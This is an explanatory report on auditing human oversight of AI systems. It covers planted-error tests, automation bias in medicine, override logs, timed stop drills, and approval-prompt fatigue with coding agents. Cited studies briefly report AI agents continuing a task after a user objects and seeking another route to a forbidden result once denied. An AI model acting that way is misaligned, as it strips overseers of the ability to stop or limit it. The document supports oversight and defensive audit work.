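A handler should override a recommendation if the evidence she sees is more than β* times as likely when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. The errors in the insurer's sample cost £270 on average. If a false override costs £27 in staff time and delay, and 3% of recommendations are wrong, β* is (97 ÷ 3) × (27 ÷ 270), or about 3.2. For photographed receipts, where 20% of recommendations are wrong, β* is only 0.4, so she should override even on weak suspicion.

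Under the theory's usual assumptions, the best *c* is ln(β*)/d'. For a handler with a d' of 2, that is about 0.6 for claims in general and −0.5 for photographed receipts. An auditor should compare the handler's criterion with the best *c* for that type of claim before calling her too reluctant.

The two measures also help test changes to the screen. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that oversee other AI, uses them to distinguish two possible effects of showing an overseer a long record of the AI's steps. The record might make errors harder to recognise, which would lower d', or give the overseer more to doubt, which would lower *c*. If an insurer compares handlers who see written explanations with handlers who don't, and only *c* differs, the explanations haven't made errors easier to spot.

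### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a planted-error test of the permission prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it.

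The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time (95% interval 11.6% to 15.8%). They caught it about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

The 97% approval rate in real use, which Anthropic put at 93% in an earlier article, doesn't measure missed errors. It also excludes the quarter of interactive sessions that start with permission checks switched off, because people in those sessions no longer see the prompts.

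Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they don't approve everything they are shown, and that the small, frequent requests are the problem. But 39% isn't a detection rate either, because users may reject a sound plan if they prefer a different approach. The planted command is more informative than any of these approval rates because the right answer was known.

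Anthropic reports no false override rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their d', which measures how well they could tell dangerous prompts from ordinary ones. If they rejected 3% of ordinary prompts, as real users do, d' would be about 0.8 and *c* about 1.5, meaning they had some ability to recognise danger but were very reluctant to refuse. If they rejected 13.6%, d' would be zero.

The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and some may have assumed the test environment was safe. Each saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether a few testers would catch nearly every dangerous command or all of them would occasionally catch one. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared, so the testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early.

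Anthropic also had a product interest in the results, which it used to argue for replacing manual approval with its own automatic check, so an independent repetition would be useful. Still, 13.6% is so low for a clearly dangerous command that a company relying on such prompts should test its own staff before assuming they do much better.

The decline over a session fits earlier research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. The paper also notes that developers who use coding agents review both the code and the agent's actions, and that little is known about whether people who are careful with one are careful with the other. An auditor should therefore plant errors in both, since an action such as deleting a database may leave no trace in the finished code.

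### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People tend to miss things more often when those things are rare. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical scans and baggage X-rays. When targets appeared in 1% to 30% of images instead of about half, people became much more reluctant to report one. The measure of this reluctance, *c*, shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, didn't change reliably.

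The shift can change the detection rate a lot. A reviewer with a d' of 2 and a *c* of 0 catches 84% of errors and wrongly overrides 16% of right outputs. If she becomes more reluctant to override and her *c* rises to 1, she catches only 50% and wrongly overrides 2%, although she is just as able to tell right outputs from wrong ones. An organisation that tests its reviewers on a batch in which half the outputs are wrong could easily mistake the first pair of rates for their performance at work.

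The size of the average shift is uncertain because the researchers could obtain data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons, and smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Reviewing an AI's text also differs from searching an image. In some classification tasks without feedback, people respond to rarity in the opposite way, by widening their idea of what counts as a target. These are good reasons to measure the effect in the reviewers' own queue.

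### Planted threats at airports

Airports routinely use planted errors. In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the security officer whether she detected it. She sees threats more often this way and gets feedback that she would almost never get from real ones. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate have to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

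For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The officers considered 34% unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through other objects, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Officers found images unrealistic much more often when the software projected threats onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto bags (8%).

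Officers at that airport detected 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overestimates the share of real threats they would catch, since unrealistic images are easier to spot. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The figures come from different settings, so artificial images can't account for the whole gap, but there is still strong reason not to treat 88% as the chance of stopping a real bomb.

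The scores are more trustworthy for comparing officers, because those who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. Likewise, an insurer can use planted errors to compare one month with the next even if it doubts the exact detection rate. It should also count false overrides, because a score that counts only hits, like the airport's, would give 100% to an officer who stopped every bag.

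An auditor who plants a large number of errors to keep reviewers alert changes the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a laboratory experiment in which adding extra images with simulated tumours raised the share of images with a tumour from 4% to 44%. Compared with a system in which two people read every image, participants found more of the original tumours but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity (d'). In a similar experiment with letters instead of tumours, the extra targets made people search for an average of 22.8 seconds, instead of 13.5, before they declared an image clear.

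### Doctors and wrong AI advice

Medical researchers have run some of the clearest tests with wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several, including a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

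| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez cautions that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The drop may therefore differ in practice. It isn't safe to assume that it would be smaller, because more frequent errors should, if anything, have given the radiologists more reason to doubt the AI. (Frequent errors don't always have that effect, as the doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment showed.)

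An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. Planted errors should therefore include cases where the AI fails to raise a warning.

Experience seems to help, though not consistently. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers saw brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. But in Dratsch's experiment, even the very experienced radiologists did much worse when given wrong suggestions. Trained reviewers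 can be misled too. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, and wrong suggestions in three of six cases still made their reasoning less accurate. The trial had no untrained group, so it's unclear whether the training reduced the effect.

Reviewing drafts is closer to what many office workers do with AI. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patients. Four drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the drafts with errors unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

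Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error. Someone who caught each error 60% of the time would still miss at least one of four in 87% of such tests, so this result sounds worse than it is. An auditor should report the detection rate per error, which doesn't depend on how many errors the test contained.

Other studies are more favourable to reviewers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first reading by either an AI or a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had done that reading. Final decisions were still less accurate overall with an AI first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

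*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI's responses. It concludes that overseeing cardiologists usually identify such errors. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it can't include fabrications they overlooked. Planting a known number of errors lets researchers measure what share reviewers catch.

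### How many errors to plant

The Wilson interval used for the AI's error rate also works for the detection rate. The table shows the interval for a team that catches 80% of the planted errors, and how many errors the team would have to catch for the whole interval to lie above 80%.

| Errors planted | Interval if the team catches 80% | Catches needed to show a rate above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 20 |
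| 100 | 71% to 87% | 88 |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 336 |

A hundred planted errors will be enough for many audits of a team, but rarely enough to judge individuals. If ten handlers each see ten errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate of one who catches eight is 49% to 94%, so it would be unfair to rank her below a colleague who caught nine.

The intervals assume independent cases, as they do for the AI's error rate. Planting 100 different errors across the team is therefore better than planting ten errors ten times each, because all ten handlers may miss the same obscure error.

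The false override rate needs a reasonable sample too. Three false overrides in 100 correct outputs give an interval of about 1% to 8.5%, and that uncertainty alone can move d' by about 0.9. Correct outputs are easy to find when experts have already checked a large sample, so the auditor can include several hundred.

### Consent and test behaviour

Planting errors involves deceiving staff, at least about individual cases. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra targets because they didn't think they could deceive professional radiologists in a real clinic. An employer can also tell staff that planted errors will appear over the next few months, and why, without saying exactly when. It should consult staff representatives and check what employment and data protection law requires.

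Staff also need to know what will happen to their results. If someone can lose her job for missing an error, she has good reason to look for signs that a claim is planted and to warn her colleagues. The organisation usually needs only team results to audit the oversight arrangements, so it can keep individual results for the private debrief.

The main objection to these tests is that reviewers may behave differently in a test than in their normal work. Reviewers who expect planted errors may check more carefully than usual, so their detection rate will be higher than in normal work. In an artificial setting with nothing at stake, they may check less carefully, and the rate will be too low. Planting errors in the normal queue avoids the second problem but not the first.

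An auditor can check the log for signs of the first problem. If handlers spend 70 seconds on each claim in the weeks before the announcement and 110 seconds after it, the test has changed how they work. The auditor can also compare planted errors with natural ones. If handlers who caught 5 of 12 natural errors then catch 88 of 100 planted ones, either the planted errors are too easy or the handlers have become more careful. The auditor can help determine which by planting some of the AI's real errors in new claims, since these are no easier to catch than the originals.

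An organisation can also keep planting errors indefinitely, as airports do. Being tested then becomes part of the job, so the results reflect ordinary work more closely for as long as the planting continues.

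## Testing whether reviewers can override and stop the AI

Reviewers who spot an error still have to be able to act on it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and the category determined how much help each person received. Advisers had the authority to override it. But they were overworked and poorly trained, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, monitors how EU institutions handle personal data.)

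Overriding an AI takes permission, means, time and willingness, and an auditor should test each separately.

| Condition | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | May she override? | Compare role documents with her rights in the software |
| Means | Does her correction work? | Have her override a known wrong output and follow it to the end |
| Time | Can she act before the harm is done? | Run a timed stop drill |
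| Willingness | Does overriding cost her anything? | Compare how managers treat and measure people who override and people who don't |

### Permission and means

To test permission, the auditor lists what the policy allows each role to do, then logs in to a test environment with an ordinary reviewer's account and tries each action. Suppose a travel insurer's policy lets handlers pay claims of up to £5,000 that the AI marked for refusal, but the software requires a supervisor's code above £500. Handlers then need a supervisor to pay claims between £500 and £5,000, even though the policy lets them decide alone. The auditor should also look for accounts with too many rights, such as a temporary worker's account that can switch off the AI for the whole company.

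Managers can withdraw reviewers' permission to override the AI without changing the policy or the software, as some did in Poland. The auditor should therefore read the instructions given to the team and ask reviewers in private whether anyone has told them not to override. Sometimes overseers had no power to begin with. The EDPS notes that when the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British pupils' grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied it.

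In a live override test, the auditor tells the reviewer which output is wrong, because planted errors already measure whether she can spot one. She then corrects it on her usual screen without help while the auditor times her. Some cases should be awkward, such as an output that is only partly wrong or one that a colleague has already approved.

The auditor then traces each correction through to its final result. For example, a handler might change a refusal to a payment of £300. The claims database could show the payment while another program writes the customer's letter from the AI's original output, so she still receives a refusal. An overnight update could also copy the AI's decision back over the handler's. An auditor who watched only the handler's screen would record a success in both cases. Neither correction would have overridden the AI's output, which Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act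 requires overseers to be able to do.

### A timed stop drill

If an AI is making many mistakes quickly, correcting its outputs one by one is too slow, and someone has to stop it. Under Article 14(4)(e), it should then halt in a safe state.

Suppose the insurer's agent pays 12 claims a minute. The auditor runs it in a test environment with dummy bank accounts. At a moment the reviewer can't predict, an alert reports that the agent is paying the wrong people. The auditor records when the alert appears, when she gives the stop command and when the agent takes its last action. The damage is

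payments after the alert = payments per minute × minutes until the agent halts + queued payments that nobody can recall.

If the reviewer takes 40 seconds to give the command and the agent takes another 20 to halt, 12 more payments go out. If 30 others were already in the bank's queue and nobody can recall them, the total is 42. If the reviewer needs approval from a manager who takes 25 minutes to answer the phone, the agent will make 300 payments while she waits. The auditor should therefore repeat the drill at night and when the manager is away.

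After the agent halts, the auditor checks what state it has left behind:

- Is anything still running, such as a scheduled job or another agent that this one started?
- Which tasks are half finished?
- Can staff see everything it did before it stopped?
- Can people carry on the work without it?
- What happens when someone restarts it?

For example, the agent may mark a claim "paid" just before it sends the money. If it halts between these steps, the customer gets nothing, and the agent skips her claim after the restart. If it sends the money first and halts before marking the claim, it may pay her twice.

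Switching a machine off is unsafe if nobody can take over. In 2009, ice disrupted the airspeed readings on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots, who had not been trained to fly by hand in such conditions, failed to recognise and correct a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Far less is at stake in an insurance office, but staff there will hesitate to stop the agent if nobody remembers how to pay a claim by hand.

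If users control the agent through a chat, the auditor should also type "stop" during a task. In many of the failed interventions in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the agent continued after the user objected. It is more dependable to stop the agent from outside, for example by withdrawing its access to the payment system.

An EDPS checklist (2026) calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where automated decisions are likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. For those uses, an organisation could repeat the drill after every major update.

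### What overriding costs the reviewer

The EDPS points out that reviewers can use their authority only if they don't fear consequences for doing so. It describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which between 2016 and 2019 compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and sent out debt notices. Staff could in theory override the system, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

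The times from the live override can reveal a similar pressure. Suppose a handler needs 2.5 minutes to check and accept a recommendation but 14.5 minutes to check and override one, because she has to fill in a form. In five hours, a handler who accepts every recommendation closes 120 claims, while one who overrides five closes 96. If their manager ranks handlers by claims closed, the handler who overrides looks 20% slower.

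The auditor should then compare how managers treat the two groups, including performance ratings, bonuses and contract renewals. Frequent overriders may have lower ratings because their overrides are bad, so the fairest comparison uses decisions that independent experts have already judged. If managers questioned 30 of 50 correct overrides but only 2 of 50 wrong acceptances, handlers will learn that accepting a wrong recommendation is safer than correcting it.

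### Reading an override log

*Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, an article in the trade publication People Managing People, suggests a quick check: choosing three workflows where AI shapes an important decision, counting the documented overrides over six months, and reading what happened after each. An enterprise architect quoted in the article says that systems usually record the final outcome but not always the disagreement. For example, if an insurer's log shows only that it paid a claim, nobody can tell from the log that a handler overruled the AI's refusal.

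According to the article, zero overrides most likely means that the AI was nearly perfect or that reviewers cannot disagree with it in practice. Whether that inference holds depends on how many outputs the AI produced. If an AI with a 3% error rate produced only 50, there is a 22% chance that none was wrong (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). If it produced 5,000, about 150 would be wrong, and zero overrides would mean that reviewers corrected none of them.

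Logs can also fail to record disagreements. A reviewer might rerun the AI until it gives a different answer, or change the information she entered, and the log would then show that she agreed with the AI. The auditor should ask reviewers what they do when they think the AI is wrong, and look for repeated runs on the same case.

Even a complete log can't show how good the review is. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *h* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. Out of *N* outputs, *eN* are wrong, and reviewers override a share *h* of those. The other (1 − *e*)*N* are right, and reviewers override a share *f* of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by *N* gives

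override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f.

Very different reviewers can have the same override rate, as these three invented teams show. Each reviewed 10,000 outputs and overrode 500.

| Team | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 500 | 450 | 50 | 5% |
| Overrides at random | 500 | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| Overwhelmed | 2,000 | 400 | 100 | 5% |

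The excellent team let 50 errors through, the random team 475 and the overwhelmed team 1,600. The excellent and random teams both had override rates exactly equal to the error rate, so a match between the two rates doesn't show that reviewers are catching the errors.

Since *f* can't be negative, the formula does limit *h* to at most the override rate divided by *e*. If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers override 5% of its outputs, they catch at most a quarter of its errors. An auditor who knows the error rate can therefore use the override rate to prove that review is failing, but not to prove that it works.

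Auditors can also use the formula to check whether reviewers behave differently in tests. Suppose the insurer's AI is wrong 3% of the time, and in a test handlers catch 88% of planted errors and override 2% of correct outputs. If they behave the same way in ordinary work, they should override about 4.6% of outputs (0.03 × 88% + 0.97 × 2%). If the logged rate is only 3%, they are probably less willing to override in ordinary work than in the test.

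### Spain's VioGén system

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a form about the case, and the software adds up the weighted answers to give a risk level, which determines how much police protection the woman gets. The EDPS reports that an external audit found officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about how much officers use their own judgment.

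The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. It appears in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that investigates the social effects of algorithms. Eticas had no access to VioGén's data and took the figure from Zurita Bayona's 2014 doctoral thesis. The police form has changed since then, so the figure can't show what officers do now. In one passage, Eticas also writes that 95% of *officers* left the score unchanged, which is a different claim.

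Officers could raise a score but not lower it, so the 5% includes only cases where they judged the risk to be higher than the software's score indicated. In the formula, *e* must therefore be the share of scores that were too low. If that share was 5%, officers might have caught nearly all of these errors, but if it was 20%, they caught at most a quarter. Nobody has published a reliable value for *e*.

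A news report in the AI Incident Database describes how police accepted a "low" risk score for Lobna Hemid in 2022, seven weeks before her husband killed her. According to the Comunidad de Madrid, the regional government, three of the last four women allegedly killed by partners or former partners in the region since October 2025 had low scores. Such cases justify an investigation, but they don't show how many of all the scores were too low. Most women in the system have low scores, and in 2021 87% of active cases were at the two lowest levels.

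Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads research on gender violence at the interior ministry, told ABC News that officers who are very experienced with the tool tend to trust its result, and that it reduces bias from subjective judgement. In a news report reposted by Alliance for HOPE, he dismisses Eticas's findings because they didn't come from VioGén data. That is a fair criticism, but Eticas had asked for the data and offered a free, confidential audit, which the ministry didn't take up. López-Ossorio fears that an external audit could endanger the women whose cases are in the system. The ministry could reduce that risk by having vetted specialists do the audit on its premises. They would rate a random sample of files without seeing the score or the officer's decision.

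Under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), in force since 30 June 2025, officers can still raise a score but not lower it, and they can raise it only if signs that the form doesn't cover make this necessary to protect the woman better. Raising a score creates work, because police must reassess a high-risk case within seven days, compared with 30 for a medium-risk one, and each level has its own compulsory protection measures. An officer with too many cases therefore has a reason to leave the score unchanged.

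Officers may also complete the form as often as necessary before the file goes to court, and the file includes only the last version. An officer who doubts a score could gather more information, change her answers and get a higher level without overriding anything. To count such disagreements, an auditor would need every version of the form.

Practice may also differ from the rules. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) recounts that in 2020 a Spanish court held the interior ministry liable for poor protection of a woman who had reported her husband. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, but officers recorded it as "not appreciated", the lowest level at the time, without further enquiries. The rule that Eticas describes should have stopped them from lowering the score, though the events may predate it. An auditor should therefore try to lower a score in a test copy before relying on the manual.

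### Whether overrides improve decisions

People who override an AI may still not reach the right answer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers were asked to check a mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw one student's exercise and a list showing which of the five answers were right. The fair mark was 8 in one version, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 in the other, making it too lenient. Teachers were randomly assigned to read that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark. The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were, on average, from the fair one.

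| The mark of 5 was | Colleague's mark | AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI ended up 22% further from the fair mark than teachers who did not. When the mark was too lenient, there was no significant difference. The confidence interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but an analysis combining the two found that the AI label had a larger effect when the mark was too harsh.

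The size of the corrections matters too. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off. The averages in the table are 46% to 64% of that error, even though the teachers could work out the fair mark from the list. An override log would count a change from 5 to 6 as a correction even when the fair mark was 8. Where outputs are numbers, an auditor should measure the distance from the right answer before and after the override.

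Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh marks from the AI because they thought it competent. This explanation is shaky because teachers gave their opinions of the grader only after choosing a mark, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions. The study was also a short survey with one exercise per teacher, and the answers were much easier to check than in real marking. The experiment doesn't show how teachers would treat an AI they had used for months.

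If reviewers in other fields also let harsh errors stand more often than lenient ones, a single override rate would hide the difference. An insurer, for example, should measure how often handlers correct wrong refusals separately from how often they correct wrong payments, because wrong refusals harm customers.

Reviewers may also pursue the wrong aim. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Participants were no more inclined to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If the organisation prefers a biased result, giving its staff more power to override the AI may not help applicants.

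### Overrides that come too late

A reviewer may correctly override the AI only after the harm has happened. For example, if a man is arrested because a system wrongly identified him, and an officer checks and releases him, his release would still be logged as a correct override.

The auditor should record when each output took effect, when the reviewer overrode it, and when the correction reached the person concerned. Suppose the AI makes 100 wrong refusals and handlers override 40 of them. They override 28 before the refusal letter goes out. In another eight cases, the customer gets a corrected letter the next day and loses nothing. In the other four, the customer has already borrowed money at high interest to pay a hospital abroad. The detection rate is 40%, but review prevented lasting harm in only 36% of the wrong refusals.

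The Spanish protocol requires officers to assess the risk before the woman leaves the police station, so that protection can start immediately. They then have up to 72 hours to finalise the assessment, but if they raise the risk level on the third day, she has already spent two days with less protection than she needed.

### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring oversight can do harm, because people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, while the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the algorithm. The EDPS likewise warns that relying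 on human operators as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems. It would reject some uses outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment.

The audit's measurements can put a number on this concern. After review, the share of decisions that are wrong is

e·(1 − h) + (1 − e)·f.

If an algorithm is wrong 20% of the time, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors and override 5% of its correct outputs, 16% of final decisions are wrong. An agency that defends the algorithm by saying a person checks every decision should have to justify the 16% error rate that remains after those checks.

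As long as an agency uses the algorithm, it has reason to keep the reviewers, because someone wrongly refused is better off if reviewers catch 40% of errors than if nobody checks. But Green objects to using the reviewers' presence as a reason to adopt the algorithm in the first place.

Laux's 2023 proposal, which the EDPS summarises, would keep human oversight but design it for overseers who may be biased or make mistakes. Overseers would serve limited terms and decide in groups, organisations would test their oversight and publish the results, and people could challenge decisions in court. Laux concedes that this wouldn't guarantee risk-free systems. Publishing the test results would partly meet Green's demand, because it would reveal oversight that doesn't work.

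Green's argument is most persuasive when nobody has measured what reviewers catch, and weaker when a test has shown that they stop most serious errors. But even excellent reviewers can't justify a system whose purpose is unacceptable.

### Responsibility without power

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish cites the Air France crash to show how badly people perform when they must take over at the last minute in an emergency. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so, which creates an illusion of human control.

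Overseers can still be at fault. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, American accident investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time. They also found that Uber's system did too little to make sure she was watching the road, a design fault they would have missed if they had investigated only the driver.

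An auditor can look for moral crumple zones in the organisation's incident reports. For each serious error, the auditor notes who was blamed and whether that person had the permission, means and time to prevent it. For example, a handler might have received a warning for missing a fraudulent claim, although the log shows that she had 400 alerts that day and that only a supervisor could have blocked the payment. The auditor should also look for people who could have prevented the error but were not blamed, such as a manager who knew about the alerts and could have paused the AI but is not named in the report.

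## Correcting what the audit finds

The remedy has to fit the failure. Training is easy to order, but it won't help a handler who has 400 alerts a day and no authority to block a payment.

| What the audit found | What to change |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch errors at first, but miss them after dozens of requests | The number and size of the decisions they make |
| Reviewers decide well alone, but follow wrong advice | When and how they see the AI's output |
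| Reviewers lack the deciding fact, or overlook it | The screen and its sources |
| Reviewers recognise errors but leave them alone | Targets, permissions and the cost of overriding |
| Reviewers can no longer do the task well without the AI | How often they practise |
| Nobody could stop the error in time | What the AI may do by itself |

Mitchell and colleagues list six kinds of remedy: friction that makes reviewers think, better-chosen decision points, monitoring of how people review, training, scheduling, and role design. They recommend combining several, since some, such as breaks, rotations and separate roles, still work when a reviewer is too tired to judge well. Their position paper draws on research into many kinds of automation, so an organisation still has to test the combination it chooses.

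### Too many approvals

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval. The guard that sends its reviewer hundreds of requests ends up less safe than the one that sends five, because the reviewer tires. These results come from modelling, not from tests on people, but they fit the decline that Anthropic found in its planted-command test.

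An organisation can ask reviewers for fewer, larger decisions. The agent could present a plan before it starts, or finish a whole unit of work and show all the changes together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists flagging irreversible actions and letting people modify what the agent proposes. An insurer's agent might ask once about its plan for a claim and once before money leaves the account, instead of 40 times along the way. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single prompts, though this doesn't prove they catch the bad ones. A plan describes only what the agent intends, so the second request has to show what the agent has done.

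Setting limits before an agent starts work removes many requests for approval. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they oversee agents partly by setting such limits. A common one is a sandbox, an environment where the agent can act freely but can't reach anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. The protection then depends on whether someone configured the sandbox correctly.

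Ordinary users may not be good at setting such limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that, in a randomised sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own permission rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach by the agent than those who approved actions one at a time (95% interval 10 to 40 points). Only 16 people wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the finding is still a good reason to have a specialist write the limits and then try to break them. The specialist should test whether the agent can reach the forbidden result by any route, because agents look for another path when someone denies a request, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

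Automated checks can pass harmless actions and send only the doubtful ones to a person. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a tool that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before Claude Code had its automatic mode. The tool approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a human. Anthropic says its own classifier matched or outperformed human approval in every comparison it made. The classifier caught 89% of the planted commands, compared with 13.6% for people.

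That is a large improvement, but the organisation now depends on the classifier. Of every 100 dangerous commands, 11 would run without anyone seeing them, and if the classifier consistently missed one kind of command, it would miss it in every session. Where the classifier refers cases to people instead of blocking them, the overall detection rate is the product of the two rates. If it flags 89% of dangerous actions and reviewers stop 80% of those, 71% of all dangerous actions are stopped.

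The customers in Vorwerck's article, which Anthropic published to promote the product, keep other safeguards. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands. An engineer at the software company Gusto reviews each step by hand when working on live systems. An auditor should plant dangerous actions among those the classifier checks, and regularly have someone examine a random sample of the actions it allowed.

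### Following wrong advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides the best-known early evidence for making people think before they accept an AI's advice. It analysed results from 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs: they made a first decision alone, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

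| Condition | Right on all questions | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When people were forced to think, their success rate on questions the AI got wrong more than tripled, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Their overall score didn't improve either. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised the overall score by almost five points. People probably lost most of that by rejecting more of the AI's correct suggestions. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first is the best one.

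Later results are mixed. Deciding first didn't help the doctors in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed outputs than those who considered changed steps, but not significantly fewer than the control group. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, they even had lower odds of an accurate judgement than the control group. Participants found considering changed steps more helpful than looking for assumptions, even though it was less effective, so an organisation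 shouldn't choose between such prompts by asking reviewers which they like.

Friction may work best where people trust the AI too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forced pauses reduced inappropriate reliance and improved final decisions when trust was high, but a ten-second "AI is thinking" message didn't help when trust was low. An insurer could therefore add friction only to claims with photographed receipts, where its AI is weak. For example, it could require the handler to enter the travel dates from the photograph before seeing the AI's recommendation.

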